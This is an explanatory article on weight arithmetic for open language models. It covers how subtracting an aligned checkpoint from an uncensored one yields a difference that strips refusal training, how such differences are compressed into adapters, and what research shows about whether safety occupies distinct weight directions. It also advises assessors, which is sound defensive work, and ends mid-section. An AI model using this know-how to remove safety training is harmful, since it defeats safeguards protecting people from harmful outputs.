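# Weight differences that remove safety training from open language models

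## Weight differences and how they change a model

An open-weight language model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Llama, Qwen and Mistral are well-known families of these models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change the weights. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Developers often publish several checkpoints of the same model, because training goes in stages and the model behaves differently after each one.

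Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. The resulting checkpoint can continue a document but does not dependably answer questions. Chat training then teaches the model to follow instructions, and at this stage developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned checkpoint. Refusal depends on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later training can disturb it unintentionally. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, cite a case in which a single pass over an ordinary instruction-following dataset raised an aligned model's harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful test requests it answered unsafely) from 5.5% to 31.8%. Uncensored checkpoints, whose refusals someone has removed on purpose, come from further training or from direct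 edits to the weights.

### Subtracting and adding checkpoints

Take two checkpoints of the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other. Subtracting them position by position gives the weight difference:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the whole list of weights, and $\tau$ is a list of the same length. To use the difference, multiply it by a number and add it to some target model:

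$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \lambda\tau$$

The number $\lambda$ is the scaling coefficient. Suppose one weight is 0.50 before training and 0.53 after, a difference of 0.03. If the same weight in the target model is 0.48, a coefficient of 1 gives 0.51, a coefficient of 0.5 gives 0.495, and a coefficient of −1 (negation) gives 0.45. The same calculation applies to every weight in the file. It requires no training or data, and it does not depend on what any particular weight does.

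When the target is the "before" checkpoint, a coefficient of 1 reproduces the "after" checkpoint, apart from rounding. Coefficients between 0 and 1 give weights on the straight line between the two, values above 1 go past the "after" checkpoint, and negative values move away from it. The effect is uncertain when the target is a third model, because no training run produced the summed weights.

The sign of a weight difference depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting an aligned checkpoint from its uncensored version gives a difference that pushes a model towards answering when added to it, and reversing the order changes the sign of every number. A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) makes for one task, and a chat vector is the difference between a chat model and the pre-trained model behind it. A safety vector is meant to hold only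 the change that makes a model refuse, but subtraction keeps every change between the two checkpoints, including unwanted ones.

### The toxic-text experiment

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that people could add such vectors, negate them and combine them into analogies. Their experiment on toxic text is the closest precedent for what people now do with refusals. To make a model less toxic, they first fine-tuned it to be more toxic, then negated the resulting task vector and applied it to the original model.

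"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gave a task vector for toxicity, which the researchers then subtracted from the original model. They generated 1,000 texts with each version from an opening phrase chosen to provoke, and scored the texts with an automatic toxicity classifier. They measured fluency as perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

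| Version of GPT-2 Large | Texts classified as toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

The most informative row is the random vector, which changed each layer's weights by as much as the toxicity vector did but had no effect. The effect must therefore depend on the direction of the change. The last row shows why a toxicity score is not enough on its own. That model produced no toxic text because it could no longer produce any useful text.

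Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within half a point of the original, so the perplexity of 16.9 is a limit they set in advance. Much of the toxicity disappeared before perplexity reached that limit. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. On a harder set of prompts written to draw out toxicity, the subtraction reduced toxic output, but much of it remained.

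The same work also included tests on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. Negating a task's vector cut the largest CLIP model's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over eight image tasks, while its accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding two task vectors to a model gave it, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task separately, and adding all eight gave it 91.2%.

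None of these experiments tested refusal. But the arithmetic does not depend on whether the behaviour is undesirable, so a method that can remove toxicity could in principle also remove a model's caution.

### Why a common ancestor helps

It is surprising that adding weight changes works at all. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no general reason why adding two useful changes should give a useful result. For two networks trained separately, it usually doesn't. One reason is that reordering the neurons inside a layer, and rearranging their connections to match, moves the weights without changing what the network computes. Nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same order, so the weights at a given position in one file are unrelated to those at the same position in the other. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) states that weight changes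 from different vision–language models cannot be compared or added without a canonical correspondence between the models' weight spaces.

A common ancestor, the pre-trained checkpoint from which two models both descend, largely removes this difficulty because both models inherit its arrangement. The usual way to check is to walk in a straight line from one model to the other and see whether performance collapses on the way. With $L$ for the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the loss barrier between models A and B, as *BUMP* (2026) gives it, is

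$$\max_{t \in [0,1]} L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

for two models of about equal loss. If the barrier is near zero, the models are linearly connected, and people often describe them as lying in one basin of the loss landscape. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names the two settings in which researchers commonly see this: the models share an early part of their training, or someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other.

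The evidence for the first setting began with image models. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) that, from early in training, a standard vision network ends up in the same linearly connected region whatever the random order of its data. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights stay in the same basin and close to one another. For language models, *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) reports that a model and its further pre-trained descendant, each fine-tuned on the same task, probably also end up in the same basin. In that study, the subject matter of the extra pre-training affected the connection more than its length did.

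Chen and colleagues tested more recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on benchmark items scored as pass or fail. Pre-training seems to create a broad basin of basic ability, with alignment forming others near it for safety, mathematics and coding. Small random changes to the weights have no measurable effect inside a basin, much like the random vector in the GPT-2 experiment, but changes in other directions can do much more damage. When the researchers moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a version of itself fine-tuned on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while the scores for general ability, mathematics and coding held up, which is close to what the maker of an uncensored checkpoint wants. The safety basin was as wide as the basin of basic ability in the Llama and Qwen models but much narrower in the Mistral model.

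Shared ancestry is not always enough. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes models that lost their linear connection to the pre-trained original after fine-tuning with a large learning rate, which changes the weights in large steps. Ilharco and colleagues also advise caution with task vectors from such runs.

Combining many descendants of one ancestor is harder still. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. In their wider tests, the results depended heavily on the choice of tasks and little on the merging method. Incompatibility between the models' internal activations predicted failure well,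 but measures that compare the differences weight by weight, such as how often their signs disagree, barely predicted it.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) report a milder result in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They combined up to twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Plain task arithmetic was the only method with reliable gains over the starting model, generally under 1% on average. I don't think the two results quite conflict, since one concerns whether each specialist's skill survives and the other whether general benchmark scores improve.

 

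Removing refusals usually involves adding one weight difference to one related model. This is a milder change than merging eight specialist models, and neither study measured it.

### Weight disentanglement

A shared basin explains why the sum of a model and a difference still works as a language model. It does not explain why the difference brings its own behaviour along and leaves the rest alone. One early guess was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network is practically linear over that distance. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the model's output for input $x$, $\theta_0$ for the pre-trained checkpoint and $\tau_i$ for the distance that weight number $i$ moves. The change in the output would then be

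$$\Delta f(x) \approx \sum_i \tau_i \left.\frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

which is each weight's movement times the output's sensitivity to that weight, added up over all the weights. If this held, adding two differences would just add their effects on the output.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the guess on CLIP and rejected it. They applied ordinary task vectors to both the network and its linear approximation and compared the two. With eight task vectors added, the smallest of their three models averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linear approximation only 57.1%, so the non-linear part contributed substantially to the model's accuracy.

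Their alternative is weight disentanglement: different directions in the space of weights control the model's behaviour on different sets of inputs. Let task $t$ have task vector $\tau_t$, coefficient $\alpha_t$ and a set of inputs $D_t$ that overlaps with no other task's. A disentangled model then satisfies

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

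Ideally, a vector for recognising traffic signs changes only the answers on traffic signs, but real models only approximate this. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the error as the share of predictions that change when a second task vector is added to the first. They found that it was small near the pre-trained weights and larger once the coefficients passed 1, which is a good reason to be wary of large scaling coefficients.

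They also repeated the addition experiment from random starting weights. The smallest model averaged 48.5% when fine-tuned on single tasks, but adding the task vectors together gave 5.5%, about where the model had started. All the task vectors had the same starting point, so sharing one was not enough; it had to be a pre-trained model.

It is unclear how far this carries over to refusal. The main tests covered three sizes of CLIP and eight image-classification tasks, whose inputs are easy to tell apart. Harmful requests are harder to separate from harmless ones, because the same question about medication doses may be harmful from one person and routine from another. A change that removes refusals therefore can't be limited to a clearly defined set of inputs.

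In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that disentanglement describes the successful outcome without giving its cause. They propose, but do not establish, that pre-trained models devote separate internal features to separate tasks. They prove that disentanglement would follow from this, but the proof assumes the linear approximation that failed on CLIP, and they accept that real tasks often share features. They also observe that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly at right angles to one another, but this is weak evidence because random vectors with that many entries are too.

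### Full differences, extracted adapters and trained adapters

People can share a change to a model's weights in three forms. The first is the full weight difference, $\tau$, which has one number for every weight in the model.

A trained adapter never involves a subtraction. Its maker keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, most often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$, the extra weights are two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model runs with

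$$W + \lambda BA$$

in place of $W$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$ but contains only a limited number of independent directions. That number is its rank, and the maker fixes an upper limit on it before training starts. Multiplying the thin matrices out gives an ordinary weight difference, so the formulas above apply to it as well.

An extracted adapter is a compressed version of the full difference. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of the difference into independent directions and ranks them by size. The maker keeps the largest few, saves them as matrices $B$ and $A$, and discards the rest. This loses information unless the discarded directions all had size zero. A trained adapter has no such loss because its rank was already limited during training.

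Both adapters use the same file format, so the format alone does not show whether a file came from training or from subtraction. Someone can also add any of the three permanently to a target model and publish the result as an ordinary checkpoint of the usual size, with no separate file to inspect.

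## What the difference between an aligned and an uncensored checkpoint contains

In any of these forms, a file's content depends on which two checkpoints its maker compared. A popular model family usually has at least a pre-trained, an aligned and an uncensored checkpoint.

Besides refusal, the chat vector (aligned minus pre-trained) contains the habit of answering questions, the tone and layout of the answers, and any skills that the training data improved. Subtracting the aligned checkpoint from the uncensored one cancels most of these, because both checkpoints share them. The remaining difference is mostly the change in refusal, plus anything else the uncensoring altered. For example, if the maker further trained the model on blunt answers, the difference will also contain some of their bluntness.

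### An example with two weights

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, refusal depends mostly on weight 1 and instruction following mostly on weight 2. Besides the three checkpoints above, there is a fourth, the sibling, which another developer made by fine-tuning the aligned checkpoint for an unrelated purpose.

| Checkpoint | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1.00 | 2.00 |
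| Aligned | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| Uncensored | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| Fine-tuned sibling | 1.40 | 2.10 |

The two differences are

$$\text{chat vector} = (1.30-1.00,\; 1.90-2.00) = (0.30,\; -0.10)$$

$$\text{uncensoring difference} = (1.05-1.30,\; 1.92-1.90) = (-0.25,\; 0.02)$$

Adding the uncensoring difference to the sibling gives (1.15, 2.12). Subtracting the chat vector from the sibling gives (1.10, 2.20). Weight 1 is nearly the same in both results, so both would probably refuse much less, but weight 2 differs. The uncensoring difference undoes five sixths of what chat training did to weight 1 but only a fifth of what it did to weight 2. Subtracting the chat vector undoes all of the change to both weights, so the sibling loses instruction following as well as refusal.

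The sibling's own fine-tuning had moved the aligned checkpoint by (0.10, 0.20). Adding the uncensoring difference to the sibling gives the uncensored checkpoint plus that fine-tuning. Subtracting the chat vector instead gives the pre-trained checkpoint plus that fine-tuning, a combination that nobody trained and that may not answer questions properly.

Comparing the two differences as wholes would miss this. Their cosine similarity is −0.97, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), so by that measure one is almost the reverse of the other.

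### Measurements on real checkpoints

Real weights are not labelled by function, but the effect of choosing different checkpoints to compare can be measured. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared pre-trained and aligned checkpoints of five Llama and Qwen models. For two of the Llama models, they also reported results for a safety-tuned checkpoint, which they made by training the pre-trained model only on answers labelled safe in the BeaverTails dataset. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and used a language model to score answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

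| Checkpoint | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pre-trained | 5% | 4.27 |
| Llama 2 7B, aligned | 20% | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, safety-tuned | 2% | 3.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pre-trained | 3% | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, aligned | 13% | 2.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, safety-tuned | 3% | 3.41 |

The chat vector of Llama 2 7B therefore greatly improves maths and greatly reduces harmfulness, so subtracting it from the aligned checkpoint would undo both. The safety-tuned difference is narrower, with no gain in maths, but it also improves safety much less.

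The difference between a pre-trained model and its aligned version can contain very different amounts of safety in different model families. Pre-trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.90 for harmfulness, not far from the aligned Llama 2 7B, and the aligned Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.30, so Qwen's chat vector contained much less safety to remove.

People who build safety vectors face the same choice. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes two approaches in earlier work. Several groups fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful data and subtracted the harmful copy from the aligned one. Another group subtracted a checkpoint from before alignment instead, which developers do not always publish. The first kind of vector is an uncensoring difference with its sign reversed, and it contains traces of the harmful data used to make it. The second kind has the same mixture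 problem as a chat vector.

### A survey's claim about subtracting alignment

Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that subtracting an alignment vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned one. They cite Ilharco and colleagues for this and describe no experiment of their own.

The cited work did not test the survey's claim about subtracting good behaviour. Its subtraction experiment on language models subtracted toxic behaviour from pre-trained GPT-2 models, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Its other text experiments used T5, an early text-to-text model from Google, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Nothing in the main text involves refusal or a chat model.

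Whether the claim holds depends on the target. Write $\theta_0$ for the pre-trained checkpoint, $\theta_A$ for the aligned one, and $\tau = \theta_A - \theta_0$ for the alignment vector. If the target is the aligned checkpoint itself, then

$$\theta_A - \tau = \theta_0$$

and the claim is true by algebra. It is also of little practical interest where the developer already publishes the pre-trained checkpoint. If the target has had further fine-tuning $\delta$, the result is

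$$(\theta_A + \delta) - \tau = \theta_0 + \delta$$

which is the (1.10, 2.20) of the toy example. Whether such a model still answers questions, and whether it answers harmful ones, needs an experiment on chat models. The toxicity result makes it plausible that subtraction would change the model's behaviour, but says little about what else the model would lose.

Song and Zheng give a reason for doubt earlier in the survey, where they write that a clean vector for an unwanted bias is hard to isolate when the bias is entangled with legitimate abilities. Their warning about misuse is reasonable, but the citation supports it only by analogy.

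### Does safety have directions of its own?

Weight arithmetic is appealing partly because it suggests that each behaviour has its own direction in weight space. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another. The largest exceptions were between related tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. They speculated that the vectors add with so little interference because they are nearly at right angles. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that they never tested whether addition requires this.

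If a small set of directions affected refusal and nothing else, a defender could protect those directions during later training, and an attacker could delete them while leaving the rest of the model intact.

Ponkshe and colleagues set out to find such a set. They took the difference between the aligned and pre-trained checkpoints and applied singular value decomposition to each matrix, as the maker of an extracted adapter would. The $k$ largest directions, written as the columns of a matrix $U_k$, became the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned checkpoint on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of the resulting update $\Delta$ that lay inside the candidate subspace:

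$$\tilde\Delta = U_k U_k^{\top}\Delta$$

The projection kept no more of the harmful update than of the maths update, though it should have kept more if these directions were specific to safety. The share of each update that survived, measured by squared size, grew in proportion to $k$, and random subspaces retained just as much.

The surviving parts differed in their effect on behaviour. The table gives results for two of the models when the researchers kept half of the directions. The maths figures come from models trained on maths, and the harmfulness scores come from models trained on harmful data.

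| Part of the update added to the aligned checkpoint | Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | Llama 2 7B, maths | Llama 2 7B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Largest half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.92 | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 53% | 1.78 | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions of a random matrix | 53% | 1.74 | 25% | 2.15 |
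| Whole update | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

The researchers conclude that updates along the largest alignment directions have more effect in general, whether the model is learning maths or harmful behaviour. The Qwen figures fit this well, but the Llama 2 figures are less even. In Llama 2, the largest half of the directions produced about 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half. The corresponding shares of the maths gain were 60% and 50%. The advantage of the largest directions over the random half therefore seems greater for harmfulness than for maths, although the table gives no error margins and the maths gain is small enough for rounding to matter.

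In the next test, which was closer to what a defender would want to do, the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, with 20% harmful, and then removed the part of the update that lay along the largest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing these directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and harmfulness fell no faster.

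Both tests assume that safety, if it has a subspace, sits in the largest directions of the alignment difference. To look more widely, the researchers compared the main directions of different updates with one another. For two updates whose main directions form the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, numbering $k_V$ and $k_W$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 when the two sets share nothing and 1 when the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so a dedicated safety subspace should make those two updates overlap the most. In every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more. The strongest overlap was generally between the maths update and the harmful update.

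In this comparison, the maths and harmful updates could look alike simply because they share a training recipe. Both started from the aligned checkpoint and used the same short recipe, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training. The safety-tuned checkpoints partly answer this objection, since the researchers trained them with the same short recipe. In those checkpoints, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update and much less with the harmful one.

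The team also repeated the weight tests on single layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B and on a Llama 3.2 1B model that they had safety-tuned with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither variation produced a clean separation. On two of the Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed steady under the projections and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below about 6%, so the harmfulness scores did not simply reflect a broken or over-cautious model.

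These results concern only linear subspaces, so a curved or more complicated structure could still exist. The study also did not subtract an aligned checkpoint from a published uncensored one, and its harmful update is the nearest equivalent to that difference.

### What a plain toxicity vector takes with it

If unwanted behaviour shares directions with useful abilities, subtracting a whole task vector should damage both. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, found this with toxicity in Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the pre-trained model on toxic text from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, to get toxicity vectors. They then collected seven other versions of the model from a public hub, fine-tuned on data such as physics books and instructions, and looked for directions these versions shared with the toxicity vectors.

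The method projects a direction onto the column space of one task vector and then onto that of another. A direction that lies in both spaces is unchanged, while one that lies in only one of them shrinks. A perfectly shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1 under the combined projection, and the researchers counted a direction as shared if its eigenvalue was above 0.85. They removed the shared part from each toxicity vector and subtracted only the remaining, unique part from the pre-trained model.

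| Version of Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain toxicity vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two averages because the researchers tested abilities separately for each toxicity vector. Toxicity fell by 47 percentage points, from 79.1 to 32.1, which is a relative reduction of about 59%, not the 47% stated in their abstract.

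The plain vector removed about two thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, so Damirchi and colleagues are too harsh in calling plain vectors ineffective there, though the description is fair for ToxiGen. The harm to other abilities is the more consistent finding. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.0 to 30.1 with the plain vector and only to 37.8 or 36.3 with the unique part.

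The two studies derived their subspaces differently, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict: separating out the shared part clearly helped here, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety cannot be isolated. They took their candidate subspace from a single alignment or safety difference, whereas the decomposition uses a pool of unrelated models to identify what is general. Its result depends on that pool, and the loss of ability was worst when there were only two vectors to compare. "Unique" therefore means absent from the other vectors in the pool, which is weaker than specific to toxicity. The result also concerns toxicity in a pre-trained model, which is different from refusal in a chat model.

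Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an uncensoring difference contains only refusal. The plain toxicity vector also came from fine-tuning on one kind of text, and its endpoints were very close together, yet it contained enough shared material to lower scores on reasoning and general knowledge.

### Evidence that safety occupies few directions

Several recent studies suggest instead that safety depends on relatively few directions in the weights. They mostly examine gradients, the changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce a model's error on given examples. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that ten directions account for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient in a Llama model, and a hundred directions for 96%. Gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more directions and generally conflict with the safety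 gradients. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction, and that training on a single safety example can restore alignment damaged by fine-tuning. *LSSF* (2026) also restores safety using only a low-rank part of a safety vector.

Some of this concentration comes from the measurement method. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are also short and similar, while answers to maths problems vary. Even so, ten directions are very few for matrices with thousands of rows. A repair from one example would also be hard to explain if refusal depended on a different set of weights for every topic.

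*LoX* (2025) defines the safety subspace as the largest directions of the alignment update and hypothesises that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting them. The overlap test is evidence against this as a full explanation, because harmful training shared more directions with maths training than with alignment. The test does not rule out the hypothesis, however, because the overlap score ignores the sign and strength of a change, and a small change in the right directions could have a large effect.

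Much of the disagreement comes from confusing concentration with exclusivity. Safety can be concentrated, so that changing a few directions is enough to strengthen or weaken it, even if those directions also affect other behavior. The gradient studies provide evidence that safety is concentrated, while Ponkshe and colleagues argue that it is not exclusive. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) accepts both points. It describes safety as having a low-rank structure whose directions are entangled with unrelated concepts, which would explain why safety training with LoRA adapters tends to do worse than full fine-tuning.

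For removing refusals, it matters more that refusal is concentrated in a few directions than that those directions affect only refusal. Someone who wants an uncensored model can accept modest side effects, so the entanglement of safety with other behavior gives little protection. Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with work in which editing one direction in a model's internal activations strongly affects refusal. They dispute the further claim that such directions form a stable safety subspace that people can edit without affecting anything else. Entanglement is a bigger problem for defenders, who want to lock the safety directions and still let customers train the model for other things.

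### Reading the label on a file

An assessor cannot rely on a file's label to establish what the file changes. In the mixed training run on Llama 2 7B, the update raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30%, the same as training on maths alone, but it also raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. A publisher could truthfully label that weight difference a maths improvement, and testing it on a maths benchmark would confirm the label without revealing the damage to safety.

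Labels such as "uncensored" or "safety vector" name the intended effect of a weight change but leave out its other effects. "Safety vector" also leaves unclear whether adding the vector strengthens or removes safety training, unless the publisher says which checkpoint was subtracted from which.

*AlignMerge* (2025) cites earlier work in which popular merging methods combined individually safe models into highly misaligned ones.

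An assessor should ask for the exact names and versions of both checkpoints, which one was subtracted from the other, and how the maker produced the later one. If both checkpoints are public, the assessor can repeat the subtraction and compare the result with the published file. A full difference should match apart from rounding, and an extracted adapter should match the largest directions of the difference. A match confirms where the numbers came from, but the assessor still has to run the model to measure their effect on refusal and everything else.

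## How large a difference is beside a trained adapter

A full weight difference takes up as much space as a checkpoint, which is 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Most of the numbers are close to zero, but each still takes two bytes. Trained adapters are far smaller. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) describes adapters of about 11 MB each that would fill several gigabytes if multiplied out into full differences.

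Lossless compression, the kind a zip file uses, closes little of this gap. *ULPack* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 and a public fine-tuned version of it, in which the weights took 343 MB and the compressed difference took 227 MB, or 66% as much. An earlier tool compressed the difference to 68%. Larger savings require either a difference with a simple structure or discarding part of it.

### The size of a low-rank matrix

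Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A common size is 4096 by 4096, which gives 16,777,216 entries. A matrix of this size with rank $r$ can be stored as two thin factors, one 4096 by $r$ and the other $r$ by 4096. In general, an $m$ by $n$ matrix has $mn$ entries and its two factors have $mr + rn$ in total, which is the count *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives for an adapter.

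| Form of one 4096 by 4096 matrix | Numbers to store | Size at two bytes each | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16,777,216 | 33.6 MB | 1 |
| Rank 128 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 MB | 16 |
| Rank 64 | 524,288 | 1.0 MB | 32 |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.26 MB | 128 |
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.02 MB | 2,048 |

The size reduction disappears at rank 2,048, where the two factors have as many entries as the full matrix. How much smaller the whole file is also depends on which of the model's matrices the adapter covers.

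### What extraction discards

Full fine-tuning places no limit on rank, so the maker of an extracted adapter has to approximate. Singular value decomposition writes the difference for one matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a direction of length one, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that piece. Keeping the $k$ strongest pieces gives an approximation $\Delta_k$, and the discarded singular values measure the error:

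$$\lVert \Delta - \Delta_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 15, so keeping the two strongest pieces retains 13 of 15, or 87%. No other matrix of rank two comes closer by this measure. (Auditors also use singular values to look for signs of tampering, which a later section covers.)

An adapter can preserve a model's behaviour much better or worse than it preserves the weight difference. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) extracted adapters from fully fine-tuned versions of Amazon's Nova models. At rank 32, the adapters retained only 35% to 44% of the squared size of the weight differences, yet most task scores hardly changed. Nova Micro's accuracy went from 85.0% to 83.5% on questions about financial tables and from 60.5% to 60.8% on medical exam questions. The largest drop at that rank was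 in Nova Pro's exact-match score on the financial questions, from 62.5% to 55.2%.

Chat training proved much harder to compress this way. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same decomposition to the chat vector of Llama 2 7B. The full chat model solved 22.7% of the GSM8K maths problems. With a rank-16 approximation of its chat vector it solved 7.1%, below the pre-trained model's 13.6%, and with a rank-128 approximation it solved 17.8%. Its MT-Bench conversation score, out of ten, fell from 6.56 to 4.73 at rank 16 and to 5.68 at rank 128.

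The gap is probably due to the breadth of the training. Chat training changes a model in many ways at once, while each Nova model learned one fairly narrow task. Vasani and colleagues also used prompts without formatting instructions, so the untuned models scored zero or close to it on several tests, and part of what the adapters had to preserve was just the expected answer format.

An uncensoring difference is narrower than a chat vector, and the gradient studies in the previous section suggest that safety is concentrated in few directions. A small extracted adapter could therefore plausibly reproduce the loss of refusal, but neither of these extraction experiments tested this.

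### Telling the two kinds of adapter apart

A trained adapter has no discarded pieces, since, as *ReGRA* (2026) sets out, a decomposition with at most $r$ pieces reproduces its rank-$r$ update exactly. The shared file format hides this difference, but the numbers inside the file can give a hint. Vasani and colleagues, who built their extracted adapters to load in standard LoRA software, divide the singular values equally between the two factors:

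$$B = U_k\,\Sigma_k^{1/2}, \qquad A = \Sigma_k^{1/2}\,V_k^{\top}$$

Here $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the directions as columns and $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values. This recipe leaves a trace, because the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$ come out exactly at right angles and with matching lengths. Ordinary training would not normally produce that. It is weak evidence of origin, though. For any invertible matrix $M$,

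$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA$$

so different pairs of factors can encode the same change, and anyone can also run a trained adapter through the same decomposition before publishing it.

The two checkpoints are more informative, if an assessor can get them. If someone trained a rank-16 adapter and merged it into a model, subtracting the original gives a difference of rank 16 in each matrix, apart from rounding, and extraction recovers it almost perfectly. After full fine-tuning, the same extraction leaves a large remainder. Merging several adapters also raises the rank, since each can contribute its own directions. Liu, Xiao and colleagues looked at 2,307 models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20% were declared to be purely LoRA fine-tunes, so an adapter extracted from a public checkpoint will often be an approximation.

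A publisher may report harmful-answer rates for an uncensored checkpoint and then distribute an adapter extracted from it. Those rates may not apply to the adapter, because it gives a different model, which perhaps no one has tested.

### Dropping most of the entries

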